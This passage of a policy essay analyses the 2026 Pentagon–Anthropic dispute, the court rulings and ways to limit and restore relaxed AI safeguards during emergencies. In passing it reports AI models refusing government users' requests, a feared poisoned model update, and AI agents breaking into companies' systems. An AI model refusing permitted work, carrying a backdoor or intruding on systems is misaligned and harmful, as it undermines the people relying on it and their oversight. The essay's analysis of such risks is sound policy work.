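|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether hostile intent matters | Yes, the law covers covert sabotage | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
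| Process | No notice or chance to reply beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Struck down this designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Upheld Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |

The wording of the statutes explains some of the difference. A court can more easily find that Anthropic is "any person" than that it is "an adversary". But both laws also list sabotage and malicious functions, and the 2018 act adds anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The dispute in the D.C. Circuit was mostly about those words.

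CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. On this reading, a supplier that builds limits into its product and won't remove them is a risk regardless of its motives.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the act as aimed at "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May she said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation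 "a spectacular overreach".

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) agrees with Henderson that the act's history contradicts the majority's dictionary definitions. CCIA also dislikes the ruling, but its members sell to the government and would naturally prefer a narrow law.

The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, though both relied on timing. Judge Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and raised no security concern until the dispute became public. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the Pentagon had kept giving it work until the company turned down the ultimatum. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his argument at length.

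Amodei refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same statement, so timing can't show which one prompted the punishment. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence. A contract dispute could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told defence contractors to stop all other business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that order. Lin's explanation therefore seems much better for the wider bans. The majority's explanation is plausible for the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which was the only measure before the D.C. Circuit.

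Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it didn't receive the formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March, though it had received a letter about the decision on 4 March. The 2018 act normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a decision, but it makes an exception for urgent cases.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argued that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, but Lin's order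 protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors.

### What could stop a model during an operation

Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority also seem to disagree about whether Claude could fail during a military operation, but they were mostly considering different ways it might fail.

In his March assessment, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a statement on 17 March, he said the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. In another statement, submitted a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers had written that real-time access to installed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now worried that Anthropic might deliver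 a secretly poisoned update.

Lin concluded that the fear of a remote shutdown had been unfounded. She also found no reason to think that Anthropic would poison an update or that the Pentagon's tests would miss a poisoned one. The government accepted that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. That left only the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin thought came largely from the company's criticism.

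The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the limits that Anthropic trains into the model, and noted that they had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. This argument doesn't depend on a remote switch, because a model could shut down this way on a network with no outside connection.

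This risk is real, but the known examples are weak evidence of its size. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control involved the commercial model, and Anthropic's government customers otherwise gave it only positive feedback about Claude's performance, according to Lin's order. A better test, which the Pentagon could run itself, would be to compare how often Claude Gov and a rival's model refuse requests in realistic military exercises.

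The majority also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation that was still under way. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with a software supplier. Lin noted that Anthropic took no action to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection before Hegseth imposed any penalty. The majority emphasised that the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. Both points can be true, because a commander who hears that a supplier is asking questions may reasonably worry even if the supplier later says it has no objection.

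### Six months to remove a model

Most civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of the president's announcement, and the Treasury's systems no longer offered Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. These agencies probably used Claude mainly as a hosted assistant, which is fairly easy to replace with another.

Hegseth said that Anthropic would continue to provide its services to the Pentagon for up to six months, a period that ended on 27 August. The department's chief information officer then sent a memo ordering its units to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. Judge Lin dates the memo 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March, so the deadline fell on 1 or 2 September. The Bot Mutiny article also reports that the units were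 to remove the products "as soon as practical" and treat the 180 days as an outer limit.

They seem to have used nearly all of that time, if not more. In her order of 27 August, Lin still referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use". The government's lawyers had also argued that the company needed no court protection partly because it had not yet lost its federal contracts.

So the Pentagon kept using a product from a company it had called an unacceptable threat to national security, even during a war. This is some evidence of dependence, though it would be stronger if the courts hadn't intervened. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the designation under Section 3252 and the wider bans. Her order didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and the designation under the 2018 act stayed in force, but some units may have paused the removal to see who would win. Others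 may have been slow because a replacement has to pass the same tests as any new model.

The Pentagon may not have wanted to finish removing Claude, either. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Officials who thought Claude too dangerous to keep would probably not have wanted another model from the same company a few weeks later, unless it was so useful that they set the worry aside.

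Contractors had similar trouble because they had built Claude into products they sold to the government. Their trade associations told the court about frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray". But replacement was possible, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The Pentagon allowed itself six months, even though it had a direct order from the president and other suppliers to choose from. The hospital in the earlier example should be able to move faster, but if ending a relaxation means removing a model and not just turning a classifier back on, ninety days may be too short for both the emergency work and the removal. The hospital would have to start testing a substitute in the first month, when it is busiest.

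The war also affected the courts. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict. Henderson, who later dissented, was also on that panel. Any supplier that goes to court to enforce a safeguard during a war should expect the same comparison. Lin assessed the harm differently in August, because her injunction had lasted five months and the government hadn't shown that it caused any.

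### What a replacement supplier agreed to

Under Hegseth's January order, any new supplier had to accept "any lawful use" in its contract. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but only through the cloud. OpenAI would run its own safety systems there, keep employees with security clearances involved, and not install models on devices such as drones. The contract also addressed domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, largely by referring to existing law and Pentagon policy.

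In an internal memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater". He was describing a direct competitor that had just replaced Anthropic, so his comment isn't evidence of whether the layer works. But the terms raise two questions about restoring safeguards.

One open question is who controls the cloud, since the word "cloud" could mean servers that OpenAI can update freely or servers inside a classified network where every change needs the Pentagon's approval. If OpenAI can change the classifiers without asking, it has more control over its model than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov, and it could restore a relaxed safeguard in minutes. If every change needs approval, OpenAI has almost as little control as Anthropic had.

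Some safeguards also depend on laws or policies that can change. If a limit refers to current Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could relax it by rewriting that policy, without asking the supplier. The government might then also be the only party able to restore it. Anthropic's limits did not depend on Pentagon policy, so they would have stayed in place if the policy changed, which is presumably one reason the Pentagon wanted them removed.

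The Pentagon accepted a supplier that runs the safety systems itself, which is odd if it feared that a supplier might switch its model off. It may have insisted on terms that make a shutoff impossible in practice, or it may have cared less about the technology than about whether a company accepted that the government decides.

### Why the military wants the last word

Officials overstated what Anthropic could do to an installed model, but the case for military control doesn't depend on that mistake.

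In a democracy, voters choose the people who command the armed forces, and legislatures and courts can restrain those people. If Anthropic's managers can forbid a lawful operation, they have a power over national defence that no voter gave them. Their successors would inherit that power, and a company with worse judgement could claim it too. Approving of the limits Anthropic chose is therefore a poor reason to let suppliers set them.

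Officers also need to know in advance what a tool will do. Suppose a warship's crew has a few seconds to respond to forty drones and several piloted aircraft. A system that picks targets and fires by itself might save the ship, but it might also count as lethal autonomous warfare, and the captain would have no time to settle that question with the supplier's lawyers. A weapon that works 98% of the time may be acceptable if its failures are random and the crew has trained for them. A refusal that depends on how a model interprets its principles is harder to plan for, because it may happen in unusual situations that nobody tested.

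Surveillance has similar grey areas. For example, people could disagree about whether using Claude to search messages collected under Section 702, some of them from Americans, is ordinary foreign intelligence or mass surveillance.

The uncertainty also grows with the number of suppliers. If an operation relies on five models from five companies, and each model independently has a 2% chance of refusing at a critical moment, the chance that at least one refuses is nearly 10%. Planning would be harder still if the companies prohibited different uses.

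Judges on the D.C. Circuit took these concerns seriously at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Katsas's concern that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao's description of it as "a fundamental black box". After Lin's decision, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty the Pentagon shouldn't have to accept. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government.

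I find most of this convincing as a reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude.

It is a weaker reason for what the Pentagon did. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have removed Claude under ordinary purchasing rules, with the help Amodei had offered, and that the record contained no discussion of any milder measure. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, also contrasts the designation with an ordinary winding-down. The government replied that Claude might still reach the Pentagon inside contractors' products. That is a fair concern, but Lin pointed out that ordinary rules can also deal with subcontractors, and that the concern did not appear in Michael's assessment.

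The appeal to lawful use also assumes that the law is adequate. Anthropic argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. If that is right, a promise to obey the law does not rule out some of the uses the safeguard was meant to prevent, and Congress could take years to fill the gap.

### A supplier with a switch and a supplier without one

Anthropic argued in court that it had no way to reach its installed models. This was probably its best argument against the charge that it might sabotage them. But it also means that Anthropic could do nothing if the Pentagon ignored the two limits. If Anthropic had agreed to relax a safeguard for ninety days, it could not have restored the safeguard afterwards.

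If a supplier can restore a safeguard on its own, it can also interrupt a military operation. Every way of placing a safeguard on a military network has some version of this problem.

| Where the safeguard is | How the supplier could restore it | What may worry the military |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the contract | By going to court, or by withholding new versions | Arguments over what the contract allows |
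| In the model's training | With a new version, if the military installs it | A refusal at a critical moment |
| In classifiers that the supplier runs | By changing a setting | A supplier who blocks requests during an operation |
| In a key that expires | By not renewing it | A model that stops during an operation |

Anthropic had only the contract and the training, which gave it the least control of the four, but the Pentagon still excluded it. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a supplier with a remote switch and a limit the Pentagon opposed would be in an even weaker position, because it could clearly enforce that limit. A company that wants military contracts will therefore be tempted to avoid both. OpenAI's agreement suggests that the Pentagon may accept some technical control from a supplier that has first conceded the principle, but such a supplier may be reluctant to use it.

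On a closed network, the supplier adds almost nothing to c, the chance that someone stops a relaxation in the bad case. The military can still stop the relaxation, so c depends on whether the military wants to, and during a war it may well want the relaxation to continue.

A new version has to pass the Pentagon's tests before anyone can install it, so restoring the safeguards could easily take months if the supplier starts work on a safeguarded version on day ninety. The military could avoid some of this delay by testing and installing both versions at the start and giving users the relaxed one until a set date. It could then switch back without the supplier's help, and no outsider would control which version it uses.

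The same network could also keep a better record of how the relaxed version is used. Claude Gov already gives prompts a risk score that Anthropic can't see. Someone in the government presumably can, and an inspector with the right clearance could use the scores to check whether the relaxed version was being used only for its stated purpose. This would answer the objection that a private company shouldn't watch military operations. But the inspector would need the power to act on the scores. In February 2026 the Secretary of War wanted the limits removed, and an inspector he could overrule would not have kept them in force.

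## Who can block or force a restoration during a crisis

In the hospital case, several people would have a reason to keep the safeguards off after day ninety, even with no Secretary of War involved. The staff may still be repairing machines, the health minister doesn't want another emergency room to close, and the developer doesn't want to lose a customer.

### Five ways to keep a relaxation going

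| Pressure | In the hospital case | What it mainly threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | The developer grants another ninety days, then another | Expiry dates and expiring keys |
| Rewriting the conditions | "Until the flaw is repaired" becomes "until the hospital is secure" | Endings tied to a condition, licences, staged release |
| Compelled supply | A government orders the developer to keep the relaxed model running | Hosted access, licences, expiring keys |
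| Switching supplier | The hospital moves to a company that will leave the safeguards off | Anything that one developer controls |
| Claiming that restoration is dangerous | Staff warn that changing models during an attack would put patients at risk | Every mechanism that leaves someone a choice |

Renewal keeps the terms of a relaxation and postpones its end date. It's probably the most common of the five, judging by the record of sunset clauses. It is at least visible, because someone has to ask for it.

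People may not notice when someone rewrites the conditions. France declared a 12-day state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and kept renewing it until 2017, according to a case study from Temple University. Just before it ended, parliament made part of the relaxation permanent by writing milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. A precise condition makes this harder. If the hospital's permission lists forty machines by serial number, nobody can easily stretch the meaning of "repaired".

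Compelled supply means a government uses the law to make a developer keep supplying a model. It can defeat any mechanism that depends on the developer refusing, such as closing an account or withholding a key. If the hospital already held an ordinary copy of the weights, the government would not need to compel the developer.

A customer can also switch to a more willing supplier, as the Pentagon did within hours of its break with Anthropic. If the hospital's developer has four rivals with equally good models, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing to take over, the chance that at least one accepts is 59%. RUSI points out that, without shared standards, each lab has to negotiate with the government alone, and argues that a common standard would make the pressure easier to resist. But competitors who agree to refuse a customer may break competition law, so a regulator would probably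 have to set or approve the standard.

Someone may object that restoring the safeguards is itself dangerous, which can be true even if the hospital no longer needs the model. An ordinary request for renewal, by contrast, depends on that need continuing. IT departments often ban all non-essential changes during an attack because an untested change could break something else. That risk is a good reason to wait three days or to restore the safeguards one ward at a time, but a poor reason to wait another ninety days.

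### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The main US law on compelled supply is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services, and to fill them before other work, when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Title III encourages production through loans, purchases and subsidies, without forcing it.

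To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs any other way without seriously disrupting that market.

According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, along with its powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and consumer credit. The president therefore can't use the Act to seize a developer's weights, but it is unclear how far the Act lets the president dictate the service that the developer provides with them.

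Suppose the US health department signs a contract for the hospital's relaxed access on day eighty-nine and gives the contract priority under Title I. The department's case would be strongest if it only wanted the developer to keep running a version that hospitals already use. Its case would be weaker if it wanted the developer to switch off classifiers that have never been switched off for any customer, and weaker still if it wanted a new model that refuses less.

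On a narrow reading of the Act, priority lets the government go ahead of other customers for something the company already sells. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. A developer could argue that a model without safeguards is a different item, and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. It could also argue that forcing it to train a model with different values would violate its freedom of speech, though the courts haven't settled whether training a model counts as speech.

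The broad reading relies on the statute's wording. Title I covers services as well as goods, and it leaves the president to judge what national defence requires. A government lawyer could argue that a classifier is just a setting on a service the company already provides, and that a private usage policy can't override a lawful order. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but never did, so the courts didn't have to choose between the readings.

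The broad reading seems stretched for retraining, but it is fairly plausible for a setting the developer has already changed for others. This is a problem for temporary relaxations, because once the first hospital gets access, the developer can no longer truthfully say that it doesn't supply a relaxed model, and by day ninety it has supplied one for three months. The developer could protect itself a little by putting the end date in the standard terms for every customer, so that the date is clearly one of its regular terms of sale.

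### The Act's own expiry date

The Defense Production Act has had a sunset clause from the beginning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals. After the Act lapsed in the autumn of 2025, Congress revived it only until 30 January 2026 and then extended it to 30 September.

The next extension was part of a stopgap funding bill. It moved the expiry to 11 December 2026, and did the same for the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that report software flaws (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Authorizing Extensions*). The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it became law in early September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Government funding also runs out on 11 December, and by late November lawmakers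 were discussing another stopgap (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*).

Another extension seems likely at some point, partly because the government is using the Act. In June 2026 President Trump invoked it to rebuild weapons stocks that the war with Iran had depleted, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

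A developer might still be subject to orders after the Defense Production Act lapses. During the 2025 lapse, agencies couldn't award new contracts with priority. But *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a briefing by the law firm Haynes Boone, notes that they could arguably still place new priority orders under existing contracts. If the health department had signed a broad contract in November, it could perhaps keep ordering relaxed access after 11 December.

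The government may also be able to use other laws in place of a lapsed power. An earlier lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, covering the whole Gulf War. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that drew on other statutes to give military orders priority. The sunset clause stayed in effect throughout the war, but it removed less of the government's power than it seemed to.

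H.R. 7688, a House bill, would narrow Title I so that the president could use it only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would also extend the Act to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. A related amendment, which went to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would limit control of civilian distribution to one year. The president could extend that by up to 180 days, but would have to report the reasons to Congress and couldn't delegate the task.

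These limits would help a developer when officials simply want a better model, but much less ninety days into a wave of attacks, because the president can declare a national emergency and renew it every year.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Under most sunset clauses, renewal gets easier with repetition. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Ackerman (2004) proposed making each renewal harder than the last. He was writing about governments that detain suspects after a terrorist attack, but the rule could also apply to relaxing an AI safeguard.

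Under his proposal, the executive can act alone for one week if the legislature is in session and for two weeks at most if it isn't. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, continuing it takes 60% of the legislature for the next two months, 70% for the following two, and 80% for each two-month extension from then on.

Suppose a health minister lets every hospital in the country use a model with relaxed cyber safeguards while a 100-member legislature is in session. At first 90 members support the relaxation, but six withdraw their support before each later vote as hospitals finish their repairs. The first approval lasts two months.

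| Day of vote | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51 | 90 | Continues |
| 67 | 60 | 84 | Continues |
| 127 | 70 | 78 | Continues |
| 187 | 80 | 72 | Ends |

The relaxation ends after about six months. If each renewal needed only 51 votes, the relaxation would continue until day 427, when support would have fallen to 48 votes.

Ackerman expects the rule to change behaviour well before the last vote. Ministers who know they will soon need the opposition's support have a reason to use their powers carefully. Legislators who supported the emergency at the start can also oppose it more easily later, because they can say that they voted for it twice and that it has gone on long enough.

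The rule also keeps a government that loses the vote on day 187 from getting around it by declaring a new emergency the next morning and asking for a simple majority again. Ackerman would lower the threshold only gradually, from 80% to 70% after two months, then to 60% and finally to 50%, so a new relaxation on day 188 would still need 80 votes.

If the crisis worsens again, the result depends on how many people are afraid. If a second wave of attacks on day 180 leads 15 members to support the relaxation again, it gets 87 votes and continues. Ackerman accepts this because he expects 80% support to last only if attackers strike repeatedly and devastatingly. His rule would make it easier to stop a harmful relaxation when the legislature is divided, but would do little when nearly everyone is frightened.

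Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects that if Ackerman's diagnosis is right, his remedy can't work. If legislators can't resist the executive after an attack, it is hard to see why they would adopt a rule that makes them resist, or keep it once following it becomes painful. An ordinary statute would be especially weak, because a later majority could amend it. It is best to adopt such a rule before a crisis and put it somewhere that a frightened majority can't quickly change, such as a constitution.

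A company could require three of the five votes on its safety committee to renew a relaxation the first time, four the second time and all five after that. Its managers could rewrite this rule in an afternoon, though, unless an outsider, such as an independent key holder, also had to agree to the change.

### Who renews, and on what evidence

Ackerman drew partly on the Roman Republic. In an emergency, the Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, to appoint a dictator with vast powers. The appointing consul couldn't choose himself, so he had a strong reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, and his term couldn't be renewed. Rome had about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none broke that limit.

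Modern governments can't easily replace their leaders during an emergency, but they can have different people decide whether to relax a safeguard and whether to renew the relaxation. In the hospital case, the developer's cyber team could grant the first ninety days, and a committee with no sales targets could decide on any extension. This protects against renewing out of habit and against a team rewriting its own conditions.

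Even an independent committee will fear being blamed for refusing to renew a relaxation. If attackers shut down a hospital a week after it refuses, everyone will know who refused, but nobody will find out about a different attack that the refusal prevented. The committee will therefore lean towards renewal, which is a reason to let the relaxation end by default and ask the committee only about exceptions.

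The committee also needs to know what has happened so far. Ackerman noticed that requiring a larger majority for each extension makes a government more likely to hide its mistakes, because it needs its opponents' votes. He would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. The committees would report to the legislature before every vote. After the emergency, an opposition-led inquiry would have to publish its findings within a year.

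For an AI relaxation, the developer could publish a few facts a week before each decision:

- how many organisations still have relaxed access
- how many of the original machines still need repair
- which tasks the ordinary model refused or did badly
- any known misuse

The developer has to delay publishing some details. A list of unrepaired hospital machines would help attackers, but most of it becomes harmless once the repairs are finished. Ackerman makes a similar point about police operations, where news of where investigators are looking is often useless within a week. The developer can publish totals now and give the committee the details in private.

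The rule also has to cover what happens if the evidence doesn't arrive. Users in a crisis are often too busy to send reports, as the FDA found with hydroxychloroquine. If missing reports count in favour of renewal, a hospital gains by not writing them. Hospitals would probably make time to report if they lost their extension by not doing so.

### A replacement and a rehearsal

A committee can refuse an extension much more easily if the hospital has something else to use. The developer and the hospital could therefore agree on a restoration plan before the relaxation starts. The plan would name the replacement and the person responsible for the change. The replacement might be the ordinary model, an open model on the hospital's own machines, or a team of human specialists.

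By day sixty, the hospital could run both models on the same hundred tasks. If the replacement does 92 of them well enough, the argument on day ninety is about the other eight, which the developer could offer to do on its own servers. Without the test, the hospital can honestly say that it doesn't know what will break, and few officials would want to take that risk during an attack.

A small hospital may be too busy to run this test, so the developer may have to do it or pay for it.

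Letting the relaxed access lapse for an afternoon on a quiet day would test the equipment, but the managers should also rehearse their decisions. Someone could play a minister who calls shortly before the access expires to demand an extension, and the managers would have to work out who has the authority to respond.

Rehearsals test the equipment better than they test the people. Three successful drills show that the hospital can do without the relaxed model, which weakens the claim that restoration is dangerous. They provide much less evidence about whether the committee would refuse a real minister, because everyone knows that the drill will end at five o'clock and that a colleague is playing the minister on the telephone.

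### The case against rigid limits

All these designs assume that officials are likely to keep emergency powers too long. Posner and Vermeule (2003) dispute this in *Accommodating Emergencies*. They argue that judges should defer to the executive in emergencies, but their reasons also apply to other limits on emergency powers.

Posner and Vermeule dispute the common fear that emergencies work like a ratchet, each one increasing executive power that never fully comes back down. They say nobody has identified a mechanism that would let powers rise but stop them from falling. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power, and they point out that individual rights may have grown too.

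Posner and Vermeule also doubt that panic makes emergency policy worse. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), they argue that fear can make people attend to a danger they had ignored. The attacks of 11 September 2001 revealed that airline security had wrongly assumed hijackers wouldn't kill themselves, and that better procedures could save thousands of lives instead of hundreds. Some emergencies have led to lasting reforms, such as the creation of social security and the end of slavery in the United States. Their *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* argues that democracy is no more likely to fail in an emergency than at other times.

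Emergency powers seem to persist often enough to be a concern, but not always. In 1973 a US Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, including one over a banking crisis in 1933, according to the Cato Institute. Their persistence is hard to explain as a sensible response to new information. But Congress gave up its requisition power under the Defense Production Act in 1953, and several surveillance powers have lapsed since.

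Rigid limits can also lead to deaths. On day 187 in the example of rising majorities, 72 of the 100 members wanted hospitals to keep the relaxed model, but the other 28 could end its use. If ten hospitals still had unrepaired machines, patients might die because a minority wanted to prove a point. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting a simple majority approve a narrower permission, for instance to finish repairs that hospitals had already begun.

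### When the residue is permanent

Posner and Vermeule's objection is strongest for a model on the developer's own servers. The developer can turn classifiers off in one emergency, on again afterwards, and off in the next, so protection need not keep falling. The developer may also learn during the ninety days that the old classifiers blocked thousands of harmless requests and prevented very little harm. It should then openly change the ordinary safeguard for everyone, instead of restoring the old classifiers unchanged, and still end the hospital's special permission.

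Copies of the weights supply the ratchet mechanism that Posner and Vermeule found missing. Suppose a government arranges for a model's weights to be lent to defenders for a year in each of three emergencies, and each two months of lending carries an independent 2% chance of a leak. Between emergencies, the government restores every legal limit and recovers every copy it knows about. The legal limits don't ratchet, but the chance that the weights have leaked is 11% after the first emergency, 22% after the second and 30% after the third, and no restoration can lower it.

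Ackerman's rule also works poorly for measures with permanent effects. It requires the least agreement to approve a measure at the start, when people are most frightened, and the most to extend it later. That suits detention, or hosted access that people come to depend on, because ending either early prevents most of the harm. Published weights can't be recalled, so the first vote, which requires the least agreement, is the only one that matters.

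A legislature could combine the two views by sorting relaxations according to whether they can be undone. A simple majority could approve hosted access, or a minister alone could approve it for a week, and each renewal would need a larger majority. Publishing or widely lending the weights would need an 80% majority from the start. That threshold would sometimes block a release that would have saved lives, but the hospitals could get hosted access the same day, so waiting would usually do much less harm.

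### Proposals on access and shutdown

Three American proposals would change who can stop an AI system or approve its use. Two are bills that Faegre Drinker described in September 2026.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The bill would require companies that operate AI models to be able to shut them down and to cut off accounts, users or patterns of activity that threaten a model's integrity. Companies would have to report any use of these capabilities to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days. The secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

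This would help restoration by ensuring that the technical means exist and that someone outside the company can force their use. But the secretary's orders would follow an incident, and reaching day ninety isn't one. The bill also wouldn't help if the secretary wanted the relaxation to continue and so chose not to order a shutdown.

An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. RUSI observes that what companies offer voluntarily "can also be commanded", as the order to Anthropic ten days later showed. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary scheme with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, with penalties.

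Officials could learn from a pre-release review what a model can do with its safeguards off, which would help them decide how short a relaxation should be, but the review wouldn't determine when the relaxation ends. The reviewing agency may also have mixed motives, because it uses advanced models for its own work and might prefer the less guarded version.

The third proposal would do more for restoration, though only when the government is the user. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests that Congress ban AI by default in certain government work, which could include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Narrow AI systems and testing would be exempt. For anything else, the president would have to describe the system, its safeguards and its users, and Congress would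 have to pass a law approving that particular deployment.

Congress could give each approval an expiry date and make it void if the government broke any required safeguard. Government employees who wilfully ignored the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, and so would companies that wilfully helped them. This would make it harder for the government to switch suppliers, because a competitor that stepped in would also be breaking the law. An official who wanted to compel a company to supply the government would also have to justify forcing it to commit an offence.

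The Institute for Law & AI itself raises the objection that a gridlocked Congress may be unable to judge complicated systems and could cripple useful government work. It proposes a new congressional office with its own AI experts, some working for the majority party and some for the minority. The office would improve the evidence before a vote, but it couldn't make Congress vote on time. Gridlock would favour restoring safeguards, because an approval would end if Congress didn't renew it. But gridlock could also end an approval during a real emergency, for reasons unrelated to AI.

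Neither bill seems to have become law by early December 2026. Like the SANDBOX Act, both will lapse if they haven't passed when the new Congress takes over in January 2027, and Lieu, Moran and Warner would then have to reintroduce them. The institute's plan is still a proposal. H.R. 7688 faces the same January deadline, but its supporters have a better chance of moving quickly because Congress has to deal with the Defense Production Act anyway. They could add the new limits on Title I to the next extension, although Congress changed only the expiration date when it extended the act in September.
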